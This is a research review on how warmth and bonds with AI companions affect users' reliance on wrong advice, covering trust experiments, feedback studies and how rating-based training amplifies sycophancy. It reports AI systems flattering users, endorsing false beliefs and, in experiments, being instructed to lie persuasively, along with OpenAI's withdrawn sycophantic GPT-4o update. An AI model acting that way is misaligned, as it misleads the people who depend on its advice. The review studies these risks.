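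A robot's skill at finding cubes is weak evidence of its skill at puzzles. All four versions of the robot were equally bad at the puzzles, so students who had become wary of the inattentive, incompetent one were right, but partly by luck.

Finally, unlike the robot, which could only point, a language model can give reasons for a wrong answer. Those reasons might make the answer more convincing or help the user spot the mistake.

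### Warm chatbots and wrong answers

Experiments with chatbots have mostly varied *warmth*, meaning a friendly and caring manner. Warmth may help create a bond, but it is not the same as having a bond.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions with four possible answers each. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 answered every question, but gave each participant three wrong answers. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, and the others had a warm one that gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web or ask another AI system, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

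Warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers (coefficient 0.72, standard error 0.33, p = 0.030). It also nearly doubled the odds that they agreed with right answers (coefficient 0.66, p = 0.057). The two estimates differ by far less than the uncertainty in either. This suggests that warmth made people more inclined to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers because only that one passes the usual threshold for significance.

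In a rough calculation from their models, the predicted chance of agreeing with a wrong answer rises from about 35% with the neutral chatbot to 53% with the warm one, and the chance of agreeing with a right answer rises from about 75% to 85%. These figures are for a question of average difficulty and a participant with average scores whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong. Sensitivity stays close to 1 with both chatbots, while bias moves towards following the advice. This is much like the case in the worked example where a bond changes only the user's threshold, but the estimates are so uncertain that the real figures could be quite different.

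Warmth did not significantly lower accuracy on the questions that the chatbot got wrong (coefficient −0.29, p = 0.347). Agreement with wrong answers could rise without an equal fall in accuracy, because each question had three wrong options and people who rejected the chatbot's answer could still choose another wrong one. Across all six questions, the estimated effect of warmth on accuracy was slightly positive and also not significant.

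There are other reasons to be cautious about the effect on agreement. The main analysis includes warmth in nine statistical models, and its effect was significant only in the one for agreement. The models also adjust for participants' general trust in chatbots and how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot, both reported after they saw the chatbot's answers. Warmth may have influenced both ratings, and someone who has just agreed with a chatbot will probably say the question was easy for it. Adjusting for these ratings could make the effect of warmth look larger or smaller than it was.

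The two chatbots were also more alike than intended. Participants rated the warm one at 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one at 4.78, so even the neutral version seemed fairly friendly. Only seven people mentioned warmth when asked how they decided whether to trust the answers, and four of those counted it against the chatbot.

Yazan and colleagues cite one experiment with a similar result in a different domain. Takayanagi and colleagues found that people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was objectively worse.

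### When an assistant contradicts experts

The same three researchers ran a second experiment and found no such effect on decisions. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. A panel of experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve the budget. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and afterward decided again.

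All participants received the same arguments, but the assistant's manner varied in two ways. It was either neutral or warm, and the warm version used greetings, praise and emojis. It also either explained its points plainly or related them to the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The second variation is relevant to companions because an assistant that remembers its user can also relate its points to that user's life.

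Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the assistant's manner. Of those who had first rejected it, 9.5% then approved it. Neither warmth nor the personal explanations detectably changed these decisions, separately or together.

The assistant's manner did affect confidence in the experts. Warmth alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a scale from 0 to 100, and so did personal explanations alone. An assistant with both features was about as persuasive as one with neither. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade, but they did not test this.

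Neither the experts nor the assistant had a correct answer, so the experiment tests deference to an AI system rather than overreliance. The city was also fictional, so a bad decision would have harmed nobody. The result is still a useful check on the first experiment. A plain assistant with some arguments persuaded more than half of those who had approved the budget to reject it, and making the assistant friendly had no measurable additional effect.

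In the first experiment, participants often had several conflicting sources for a factual question, and a friendly tone might have decided which one they believed. In the second, they heard detailed arguments for only one side and had nothing to look up. Warmth may matter more when people have little else to go on, but no one has tested that directly.

In research on financial advice, affective trust plays a larger role. Dolan (2026), in *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted*, describes experiments in which Hermann and Alberhasky asked people in relationships to imagine they had inherited $10,000. Participants chose between a safer fund and a riskier one, and were then advised to switch. They were more willing to follow this advice from their romantic partner than from an AI adviser, and affective trust predicted this willingness much better than cognitive trust did.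 When the researchers named the AI adviser Alex, participants were as willing to follow its advice as their partner's.

If a name alone can do that, months of companionship might do more. But participants only said what they would do with imaginary money, and neither fund was the wrong choice. The flood experiment also suggests otherwise, since trust in the assistant's competence predicted whether people followed it, but emotional trust did not.

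### How competence compares with warmth

A bond is less of a worry if users care far more about competence than warmth. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of each. The 58 participants each discussed one assigned topic, such as biology or relationships, with all nine versions of the chatbot and rated each version afterward.

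Competence affected trust much more than warmth did. Moving from minimal to maximal competence raised the average trust rating by 2.3 points on a scale from 1 to 7, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. Increasing warmth beyond the medium level had no detectable further effect.

This is good evidence that people don't trust every chatbot that is nice to them. In Kadambi's experiment, warmth added about the same amount of trust at every level of competence, whereas the robot dog's attentiveness mattered mainly if it had performed badly.

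However, the comparison depends on how different the levels were. A chatbot told to show minimal competence may have been so useless that anyone could see it deserved little trust. The woman with the sore back has a harder problem, because a wrong answer about drug interactions can be as fluent and orderly as a right one. When competence is hard to judge, warmth could have more influence than it had in this comparison.

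Trying nine versions in a row would also have drawn participants' attention to the differences between them, whereas most users judge only one or two assistants. The study asked participants a single question about how much they trusted the AI and gave them no advice to follow or reject. People who report more trust in an assistant do not always rely on it more. In the flood experiment, participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its advice.

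Competence also made people feel closer to the chatbot, by 0.4 to 0.5 points, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for warmth. Closeness therefore partly reflected how capable the chatbot seemed, which counts slightly against the first premise.

### People who talk to an AI for weeks

None of these experiments lasted long enough to create much of a bond. The best longer-term evidence comes from a four-week trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers made the model more or less "relationship-seeking" by adjusting its internal activations. The most relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user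 as a person, while the least relationship-seeking were formal and distant.

People liked the relationship-seeking versions more, by 5.4 points out of 100, and were sadder when their conversations ended for the week, by 6.0 points. They did not find these versions more helpful (the difference was 0.2 points, with a plausible range from −1.9 to 2.3). But they reported relying on them 2.7 points more (p = 0.042).

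As the third premise predicts, people relied more on a system that they liked more but did not consider more useful. Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from the kind of person who chooses a friendly AI. But the effect is small, and the measure of reliance combines two statements. One was about having used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week. The other was about wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions, which may be closer to missing the AI than to following its advice. Higher ratings on either statement could have produced the increase.

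The topic of conversation had a larger effect. Participants assigned emotional and personal topics reported 8.6 points more reliance than those who debated government policy, but rated the AI 4.3 points less helpful. The gap in reliance grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. This may be because people can act on advice about their career or relationships, while there is little they can do with an argument about government policy. The result therefore adds less support than it seems to for the idea that reliance can grow without a matching belief in usefulness.

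Kirk and colleagues did not check whether the advice people acted on was correct. The more relationship-seeking versions of the model scored higher on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so their advice may have differed in content as well as manner.

Some users of AI companions defer to them in real conversations. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, examined 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding those that consisted only of role-play. In 22 transcripts, the user treated the AI's personal advice or assessments as credible. In 13, the user gave it authority over an emotionally important judgement, such as whether they were overthinking a problem in a relationship.

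These figures, 19% and 11% of the transcripts, aren't estimates for users in general, because people chose whether to donate their conversations. Nguyen and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was right, and many of the questions had no clear answer. Not all of these users had long relationships with an AI, either. Of the 63 people in the wider sample whose records had usable dates, half had a history of a few hours or less.

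Other long-term research has focused on different outcomes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed a group of Character.AI users and measured well-being, chatbot use, self-disclosure and time spent with people in person. Of the 439 who completed the second survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Recording how often such users follow right and wrong advice, at the start and again months later, would test the third premise much more directly.

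### Why closeness might increase reliance

One possible mechanism is a *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one quality leads people to rate other qualities more highly. A user who finds a companion kind may also come to think it clever. Kadambi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, finding that greater warmth raised ratings of the chatbot's competence by about 0.4 points out of 7. Greater competence had a larger effect on ratings of warmth, raising them by about 1 point. These may not be pure halo effects, because a model instructed to be cold may also have given less useful answers.

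In the same study, a separate group of 57 people tried chatbots that differed in two kinds of empathy. Chatbots instructed to show more understanding of the user's perspective were rated 0.7 to 0.8 points higher on competence and about 0.5 points higher on trust. Instructions to share the user's feelings had no detectable effect on either rating. If this holds for companions, one that shows it has followed what the user is doing will gain more trust in its ability than one that only cheers. A student in the robot experiment reasoned similarly: "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is". This reasoning is partly sound, because an adviser who misunderstands a question will rarely answer it well, but an assistant can understand a question about blood thinners perfectly and still get the answer wrong.

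*How AI Companionship Develops* cites studies in which users felt that their AI companions were emotionally and functionally reliable. This may be a halo effect, or the companions may have worked well. The four-week trial is evidence against a strong halo effect, because people liked the relationship-seeking versions more but didn't rate them as more helpful. In the flood experiment, warmth did not detectably raise trust in the assistant's competence either.

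Closeness might also make people more forgiving. Some students in the robot experiment identified with the attentive robot and excused its mistakes because they made mistakes too. One said, "I also do not get it right all the time". Manor and colleagues suggest that identifying with the robot preserved students' trust by making them more tolerant of errors.

The support for this comes almost entirely from interviews in which students gave these reasons after the event. The researchers did not measure or vary identification. However, Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily when it seemed more human.

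Forgiveness need not lead to overreliance. The sister in the earlier example forgives her brother for forgetting to pick her up, but she still books a taxi. However, someone who excuses an assistant's mistake may also ignore it when judging the next answer. Forgiveness also requires the user to notice the mistake. The students could see when the robot brought them to a useless cube, but nobody told them which of its puzzle answers were wrong, so any forgiveness must have concerned the search and carried over to the puzzles. Forgiveness can't easily explain why participants in *The Decision to Verify* agreed with a warm chatbot, because they weren't told which of its answers were wrong, though some may have worked it out from other sources.

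A third possibility is that people check a friend's advice less often. Of these experiments, only *The Decision to Verify* recorded checking, and warmth had no detectable effect on it. Checking seemed mostly habitual, since 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. Warmth may instead have changed how people weighed conflicting answers, which is the explanation Yazan and colleagues prefer.

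This is only weak evidence against the mechanism. The estimate for ordinary websites is so uncertain that warmth could have cut the odds of checking to a tenth or tripled them. People who trusted chatbots more in general were much less likely to visit ordinary websites. If a long bond raises general trust, it could reduce checking, and a session of about 20 minutes would not show this. But the researchers measured trust at the end of the session and did not vary it, so the link between trust and checking may not be causal.

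Even a large drop in checking would do harm only if the checks were catching mistakes. In this experiment, people who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, perhaps because the researchers chose questions on which online sources disagree.

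## Whether users learn from experience how reliable an assistant is

The argument's fourth premise is that when a user follows wrong advice because she likes her companion, ordinary use corrects this error too little or not at all. The argument needs this premise because a user who finds out that an answer was wrong can be more careful with the next one, and so may not keep making the error for long.

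The most direct way to learn how accurate an adviser is is to see how its advice turns out, as when a cake fails to rise or the tax office sends a fine. A person can also compare advice with what she already knows. If a companion gets the plot of her favourite novel wrong, she has some reason to doubt its account of novels she hasn't read. A third cue, how confident the adviser sounds, is a poor guide. *Trust is a two way street* cites research in which people took confidence as a sign of accuracy even though the two were weakly related at best, and even when advisers exaggerated their confidence to gain influence.

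### Learning about an adviser without feedback

Psychologists often study advice with the *judge-adviser method*. A participant answers a question, receives advice and then answers again, and the difference between the two answers shows how much the advice influenced her. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists typical tasks, such as estimating when the Suez Canal opened or what a person in a photograph weighs. Researchers first used the method with human advisers and later with AI systems.

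*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports an early series of studies in which people gave advice less weight than their own opinions. Participants also formed a view of an adviser quickly, and the results suggested that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain.

People can sometimes tell good advisers from bad ones without being told the right answers. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2021) describes an experiment in which 46 people judged which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots. They did this 500 times, with advice from four virtual advisers, two of whom were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback. The more accurate advisers had more influence in both groups.

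Participants without feedback could have done this by noticing how often an adviser agreed with them. If a participant is right with probability *a*, an adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The participants were right about 70% of the time, so they would have agreed with the better advisers on 62% of trials and with the worse ones on 54%. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people make this small difference more informative by giving more weight to agreement on answers they feel sure of.

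With this method, people learn very little about an adviser when they don't know the answer themselves, which is often why they consult an AI assistant. Someone who is only guessing, so that *a* is 50%, will agree with every adviser half the time, however good the adviser is.

The method also fails if the adviser's answers depend on the user's. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied agreement separately from accuracy. When participants received no feedback, they rated advisers who agreed with them as more competent. The advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings and only a small effect on how much the advice influenced participants. An assistant that tells users what they want to hear, as the more relationship-seeking models in the four-week trial tended to do, could therefore seem more competent than it is.

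Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, let people choose their adviser. In one task, participants estimated the years of historical events. One adviser missed the correct year by about 4 years on average. The other stayed close to the participant's own estimate and missed by about 16. Participants who had received feedback while getting to know the advisers chose the accurate one 83% of the time, but those without feedback chose it only about half the time. Each group had only about 30 people, but the difference between them is large.

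People seem to judge software in a similar way. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked people to predict whether speed daters wanted to meet again, with help from a computer model. When participants knew nothing about the model's performance, they relied on it more if it had agreed with their confident predictions. Once they learned its overall accuracy, they mostly based their reliance on that instead.

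### Conversations with an assistant that is always wrong

The advisers in those experiments gave short answers, whereas a language model can argue for its answer and respond to objections. The most direct test of the fourth premise comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They ran four experiments using 30 difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question asked whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool. (It falls.)

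Participants answered all the questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and Jones and colleagues recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

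The first experiment had 123 students and used the language model GPT-4.5. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The second had 128 students and was the same except that participants never learned the correct answers. The table shows how often the adviser persuaded the participant in the fifth conversation of each experiment.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Previously always right | Previously right half of the time | Previously always wrong |
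|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Language model | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Language model | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4 | Language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

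When students received feedback, they relied less on an assistant that had been wrong four times than on one that had been right four times. The assistant's record made no detectable difference to their reliance when they received no feedback.

In both experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had felt very unsure about, which made persuasion easy. In the third experiment, a harder test, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. As before, a bad record reduced the assistant's influence only when students received feedback. The gap between 38% and 48% without feedback could easily be due to chance.

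Feedback helped students judge the assistant's record, but there is little sign that it helped them spot a particular wrong answer. In the third experiment, an assistant with a perfect record and confirmed answers talked 67% of students out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of. In the first, the assistant with a perfect record won 96% of the arguments in which it was wrong. In the worked example's terms, feedback mostly changed the students' threshold for following advice, not their sensitivity. Following advice more readily is a reasonable response to a good record, but it leaves people exposed to a reliable assistant's occasional mistakes.

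### Why students did not learn without feedback

The students noticed some wrong answers. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, before the assistant had a track record, students sided with it in 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. But students who resisted a wrong answer did not become warier of the assistant later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

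The design also made learning unusually difficult. Each student had answered the first four questions with high confidence but got only two right. The assistant agreed with two of the four answers regardless of its own accuracy. Its agreement therefore gave students no information about how accurate it was, as the formula predicts for someone who is right half of the time.

Participants in Yaniv and Kleinberger's studies had more evidence of how much their advisers knew. As Jones and colleagues explain, the participants were estimating years, and an adviser who dated the United States Constitution to 1450 would have revealed his ignorance. So would one who gave a very wide range of dates. When there are only two options, neither answer looks absurd, and a fluent assistant can explain away an answer that seems odd.

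The null result without feedback therefore applies best to subjects on which users' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. A nurse who asks about wound care, or a keen cook who asks about sauces, should do better. Even so, confidence helped only people whose first answer was right. Jones and colleagues estimate that the assistant would persuade 82% of people who were 50% confident in a correct answer, compared with 60% of those who were 90% confident. Confidence made much less difference among people whose first answer was wrong.

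Other features of the experiments limit what they can show about companions. Participants had five short conversations in a single session and gained nothing from being right. The model also argued for wrong answers because it was instructed to, whereas most of a companion's mistakes are presumably unintended. It is unclear whether deliberate or unintended wrong answers are more convincing.

### High initial trust and the effect of conversation

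Trust in the assistant was high from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to be cautious at first and to trust it more as it proved itself. Their fourth experiment recruited adults online and gave them either GPT-5 or another participant as an adviser, with feedback after every conversation. In disagreements during the first conversation, GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time and human advisers 50%. After four correct answers, GPT-5's success rate was 90%, which was not a reliable increase. After two right and two wrong answers, it was 55%.

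A good record may still add some trust. In an unplanned comparison by Jones and colleagues that better accounted for how often the adviser was right, the model's success rose from 74% to 90%. But the loss of trust after visible errors was larger and more consistent. In the second experiment, where students never learned of the errors, persuasion did not change systematically from one conversation to the next.

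Human advisers gained little from a perfect record, perhaps because many of them explained even correct answers badly. One defended a true claim by saying that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The model's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers' messages. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI, but 94% of those who talked to the model recognised it as AI. If the explanations account for the difference, an AI companion that explains things well could gain more from a run of good answers than a knowledgeable friend who explains things badly.

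The third experiment also tested whether conversation helps an assistant build trust. Some students saw only a one-line hint stating the supposed answer. Conversations persuaded 42% of students, while hints persuaded 17%. But on the main measure, a good record helped hints about as much as it helped conversations. Students may have learned whether the source was usually right without forming a closer relationship by talking to it. A second measure, based on changes in confidence, suggested that the record mattered more in conversation, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

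Flattery is the part of these conversations most relevant to bonding. When Jones and colleagues classified the language models' tactics across all four experiments, flattery had one of the clearest links with success. If the model's opening message contained flattery, its odds of winning the disagreement were about 2.5 times as high, after accounting for how the participant had begun. But flattery was not assigned at random, and a model may flatter people who already seem receptive. Flattery is clearly not necessary, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive despite flattering in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. The experiments on warmth described above also had mixed results.

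### What participants said about the assistant

Participants' opinions of the assistant did not always match their behaviour. In the first experiment, students whose assistant had been wrong four times rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just adopted its fifth answer. Timing may explain part of this gap, because students gave the rating after learning whether that answer was correct.

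That explanation does not work for the second experiment, in which nobody received feedback. Students rated how often the assistant made errors on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 3.0 if it had always been right and 4.0 if it had always been wrong. They had some sense of the difference, but both assistants persuaded them about equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that this awareness was too weak to affect behaviour. Alternatively, students may have based their ratings on their own decisions, since someone who has rejected several answers will naturally say that the assistant made several mistakes.

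Even with feedback, students had trouble telling why an assistant was wrong. In the first experiment, students whose assistant had always been wrong thought it was about as likely to have been instructed to be wrong as to have made honest mistakes. A user who mistakes deliberate steering for honest error may be too ready to give the assistant another chance.

### Which requests produce feedback

The experiments gave people either immediate, authoritative feedback or none. The feedback users get on requests to a companion falls between these extremes, and the same user may make all the requests listed below in a single week.

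| Request | What happens afterwards | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a loaf of bread | The loaf rises or stays flat that evening | Quick |
| Whether she can deduct the cost of a home office from her taxes | The tax office objects a year later, or never checks | Delayed, and perhaps absent |
| What to write to a friend after a quarrel | The friend replies warmly, coldly or not at all | Confounded |
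| Whether she was right to keep her dying father at home | Nothing that happens later settles the question | Absent |

If a loaf made from an assistant's recipe comes out flat, that is fairly good evidence against the recipe, although the yeast may have been old. After following tax advice, a user can mistake silence from the tax office for confirmation when nobody has checked the return. If the assistant helps write a message to a friend, her reply also depends on her mood and the history of the friendship, and the user never sees how she would have responded to a different message. Lu and Yin describe a similar problem in college admissions, where a college can't observe how an applicant it rejected would have done.

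Users can get clear feedback on one aspect of an assistant's advice and little on another. A cook who follows a companion's advice to take chicken out of the oven early will know at dinner whether it is tender. But undercooked chicken often makes nobody ill, so a pleasant meal is weak evidence that the advice was safe. She could come to trust the companion's cooking advice for good reasons and still be wrong about its safety, which matters most.

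Many of the questions people ask about grief have no correct answer, so overreliance on an assistant has no clear meaning for them. The idea does apply when a bereaved user asks a factual question, such as whether she can safely stop taking an antidepressant.

### Where a bond could matter most

If a bond affects reliance at all, the effect should last longest when users get no feedback. This is an inference, because Jones and colleagues did not vary how close participants felt to the assistant. In the first experiment, for example, they instructed the model to build rapport with every participant.

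Feedback should pull a user's trust towards the assistant's actual record. A player whose character keeps dying after she follows a companion's tips will eventually stop following them, however fond of it she is. She gets no such feedback on advice about her father's death, so any extra trust that comes from the bond can persist. When a bad outcome could have more than one cause, she also has to decide who was at fault. If her friend reacts badly to a message the companion suggested, she may blame the friend because she is fond of the companion. Some students in the robot dog experiment similarly made excuses for their attentive robot.

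Many of the American companion users surveyed had already asked AI for advice on personal matters, where outcomes are often hard to interpret.

A serious objection to this inference is that people in the second experiment who had little or no bond with the assistant already adopted its answer about 89% of the time, which left little room for a bond to add anything. The lack of feedback alone may be enough to sustain overreliance. In the third experiment, where students felt sure of their answers, the rates without feedback were 38% and 48%, so a bond could have made more difference. A bond may therefore matter most when a user doubts the advice but has no way to check it. The woman with the blood thinner would be in that position if she vaguely remembered a warning about painkillers.

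### What long use might teach

Months of use could correct users' trust in ways that five conversations can't. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, describes a cycle in which people use a language model, then adjust their trust based on their experience with its answers and how much is at stake. With each cycle, they become more aware of the model's limitations.

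This is plausible, since regular users see many more errors than the students did. Suppose someone asks 20 questions a week, the assistant gets 5% of them wrong, and she can check a fifth of the answers. She will discover about ten mistakes a year. Users can also learn from other people. A pharmacist who contradicts the companion tells the user something she might never learn from taking the tablets, and one such correction could make her more cautious about all its medical advice.

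But qualitative evidence of this kind can't show how often people follow wrong answers, and in Jones and colleagues' experiments people sometimes recognised an assistant's errors without relying on it less. The errors users discover are also an unrepresentative sample, because they come mostly from subjects that users know well or where results arrive quickly. If the companion is right on 95% of questions about recipes and games but only 80% of questions about drug interactions, a user who spends a year checking its recipes will judge its cooking advice accurately but overestimate its medical advice. Jones and colleagues did not test whether trust earned in one subject carries over to another. If it does, frequent feedback about games and recipes could make users more willing to follow medical advice they can't check.

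## What happens when user ratings reward closeness

The experiments described so far mostly held the assistant's reliability fixed and measured how people responded. But companies use people's ratings to train and choose their models, so users' feelings can also change the assistant. If the woman with the sore back gives an answer a thumbs-up because it was kind, the company may take her rating as a sign that the answer was good. Enough ratings like hers could make later versions of the companion kinder and less accurate.

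### From a rating to a change in behaviour

Training on votes usually starts with people comparing pairs of answers to the same request and choosing the one they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those votes by giving each answer a score. The reward model can also learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers, by predicting which answers users will approve of. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody rates these new answers, so any bias in the original ratings spreads to requests the raters never saw.

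Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In the standard method, the difference between two scores, *r*, determines the predicted vote:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If people prefer answer A in 60% of comparisons, its score is about 0.4 higher than B's. Training then shifts the odds that the assistant gives A rather than B:

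new odds = old odds × *e*^(*β*(*r*A − *r*B))

Here *β* is the strength of the training, meaning how far it can move the assistant away from its original behaviour.

Suppose a model originally agrees with a certain false belief 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. At a strength of 1, training raises agreement to 27%. At a strength of 5, it raises agreement to 65%. If raters had preferred the correction by the same margin, the stronger training would have cut agreement to 3%. A slight preference among raters can therefore produce a large change in either direction. A model that rarely makes the mistake is safer, since the same training would raise agreement from 1% to only 7%. (The example assumes that all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another. In practice, a few answers with very high scores can dominate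 strong training.)

The formulas use only differences between scores, so affection that raised a user's opinion of every answer equally would cancel out when she compared two answers from the same companion. Closeness can distort this kind of training only if it makes her favour some answers over others, such as kind or agreeable ones. Affection matters more directly when a company compares whole models, because a better-liked model can then beat a more accurate one.

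Shapira and colleagues tested real reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief or objection. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The corrections scored higher on average on most prompts, but the endorsements did on roughly 30–40%. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, it agreed with users more often on that 30–40% and less often on the others. Training on ratings can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it.

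The balance may be worse when users rate their own conversations, as they do with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Someone who holds a false belief will probably prefer an answer that agrees with it, whereas an independent rater might not. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

### What people reward

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people rate an AI that takes their side. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In two others, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a single reply.

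Across the experiments, people rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher for quality. In the two experiments for which the researchers report percentages, the live chats and one of the imagined disputes, people also trusted the endorsing AI 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Part of this extra trust was in the AI's capability. After the live chats, people whose AI had endorsed them were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A company that chose between the AIs by these ratings would have picked the one that made people less willing to make amends.

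In one experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply sounded warm and humanlike or neutral and machine-like. People rewarded agreement, but tone made no detectable difference to their quality ratings or their intention to return. A companion that sides with its user could therefore earn high ratings even in a neutral tone, while a warm one that disagrees might be rated poorly.

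The experiments had no neutral reply, so they can't show whether people rewarded endorsement or penalised criticism. This matters little for training, because both push the model towards agreement. A larger limitation is that the quarrels had no factually correct answer, so the results concern judgement more than accuracy.

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, described earlier, shows that the timing of a rating matters too. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions of the model 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the relationship-seeking versions had lost some of their appeal and the distant ones had gained some. A company that collects ratings after single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a relationship-seeking model later.

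Such ratings also don't measure the attachment that develops over time. Participants became sadder about saying goodbye as the weeks passed, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, although most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. After a month, those versions had raised people's wish for future AI companionship by 5.8 points. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had just one conversation, which had no detectable effect on this wish a month later.

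Kirk and colleagues varied the strength of a model's relationship-seeking on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 left the model unchanged. Engagement and attachment both peaked at about +0.5, and the most extreme version put people off. Training on ratings could therefore settle near the level that creates the most attachment, though it probably would not reach the extreme. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was already at +0.28. They also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Ratings may have contributed to this trend, but developers may also have made their models friendlier on purpose.

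The wording of a rating question may help. Participants did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, and this hardly changed over the month. A company that trained on helpfulness ratings would therefore have had less reason to choose the friendlier model than one that asked how much people liked it. However, people can also find a wrong answer helpful.

Ratings from ordinary use show a similar problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution or repeatedly wrote messages for them to send to a romantic interest. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.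 But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

Approval of some kinds of these conversations fell below average when users appeared to have acted on them. Some people who had sent messages written by the AI regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". This fits the earlier evidence on outcome feedback, since a rating given before the outcome can't take it into account. But users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and the researchers did not control who acted on their conversations.

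### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ratings contributed to this behaviour.

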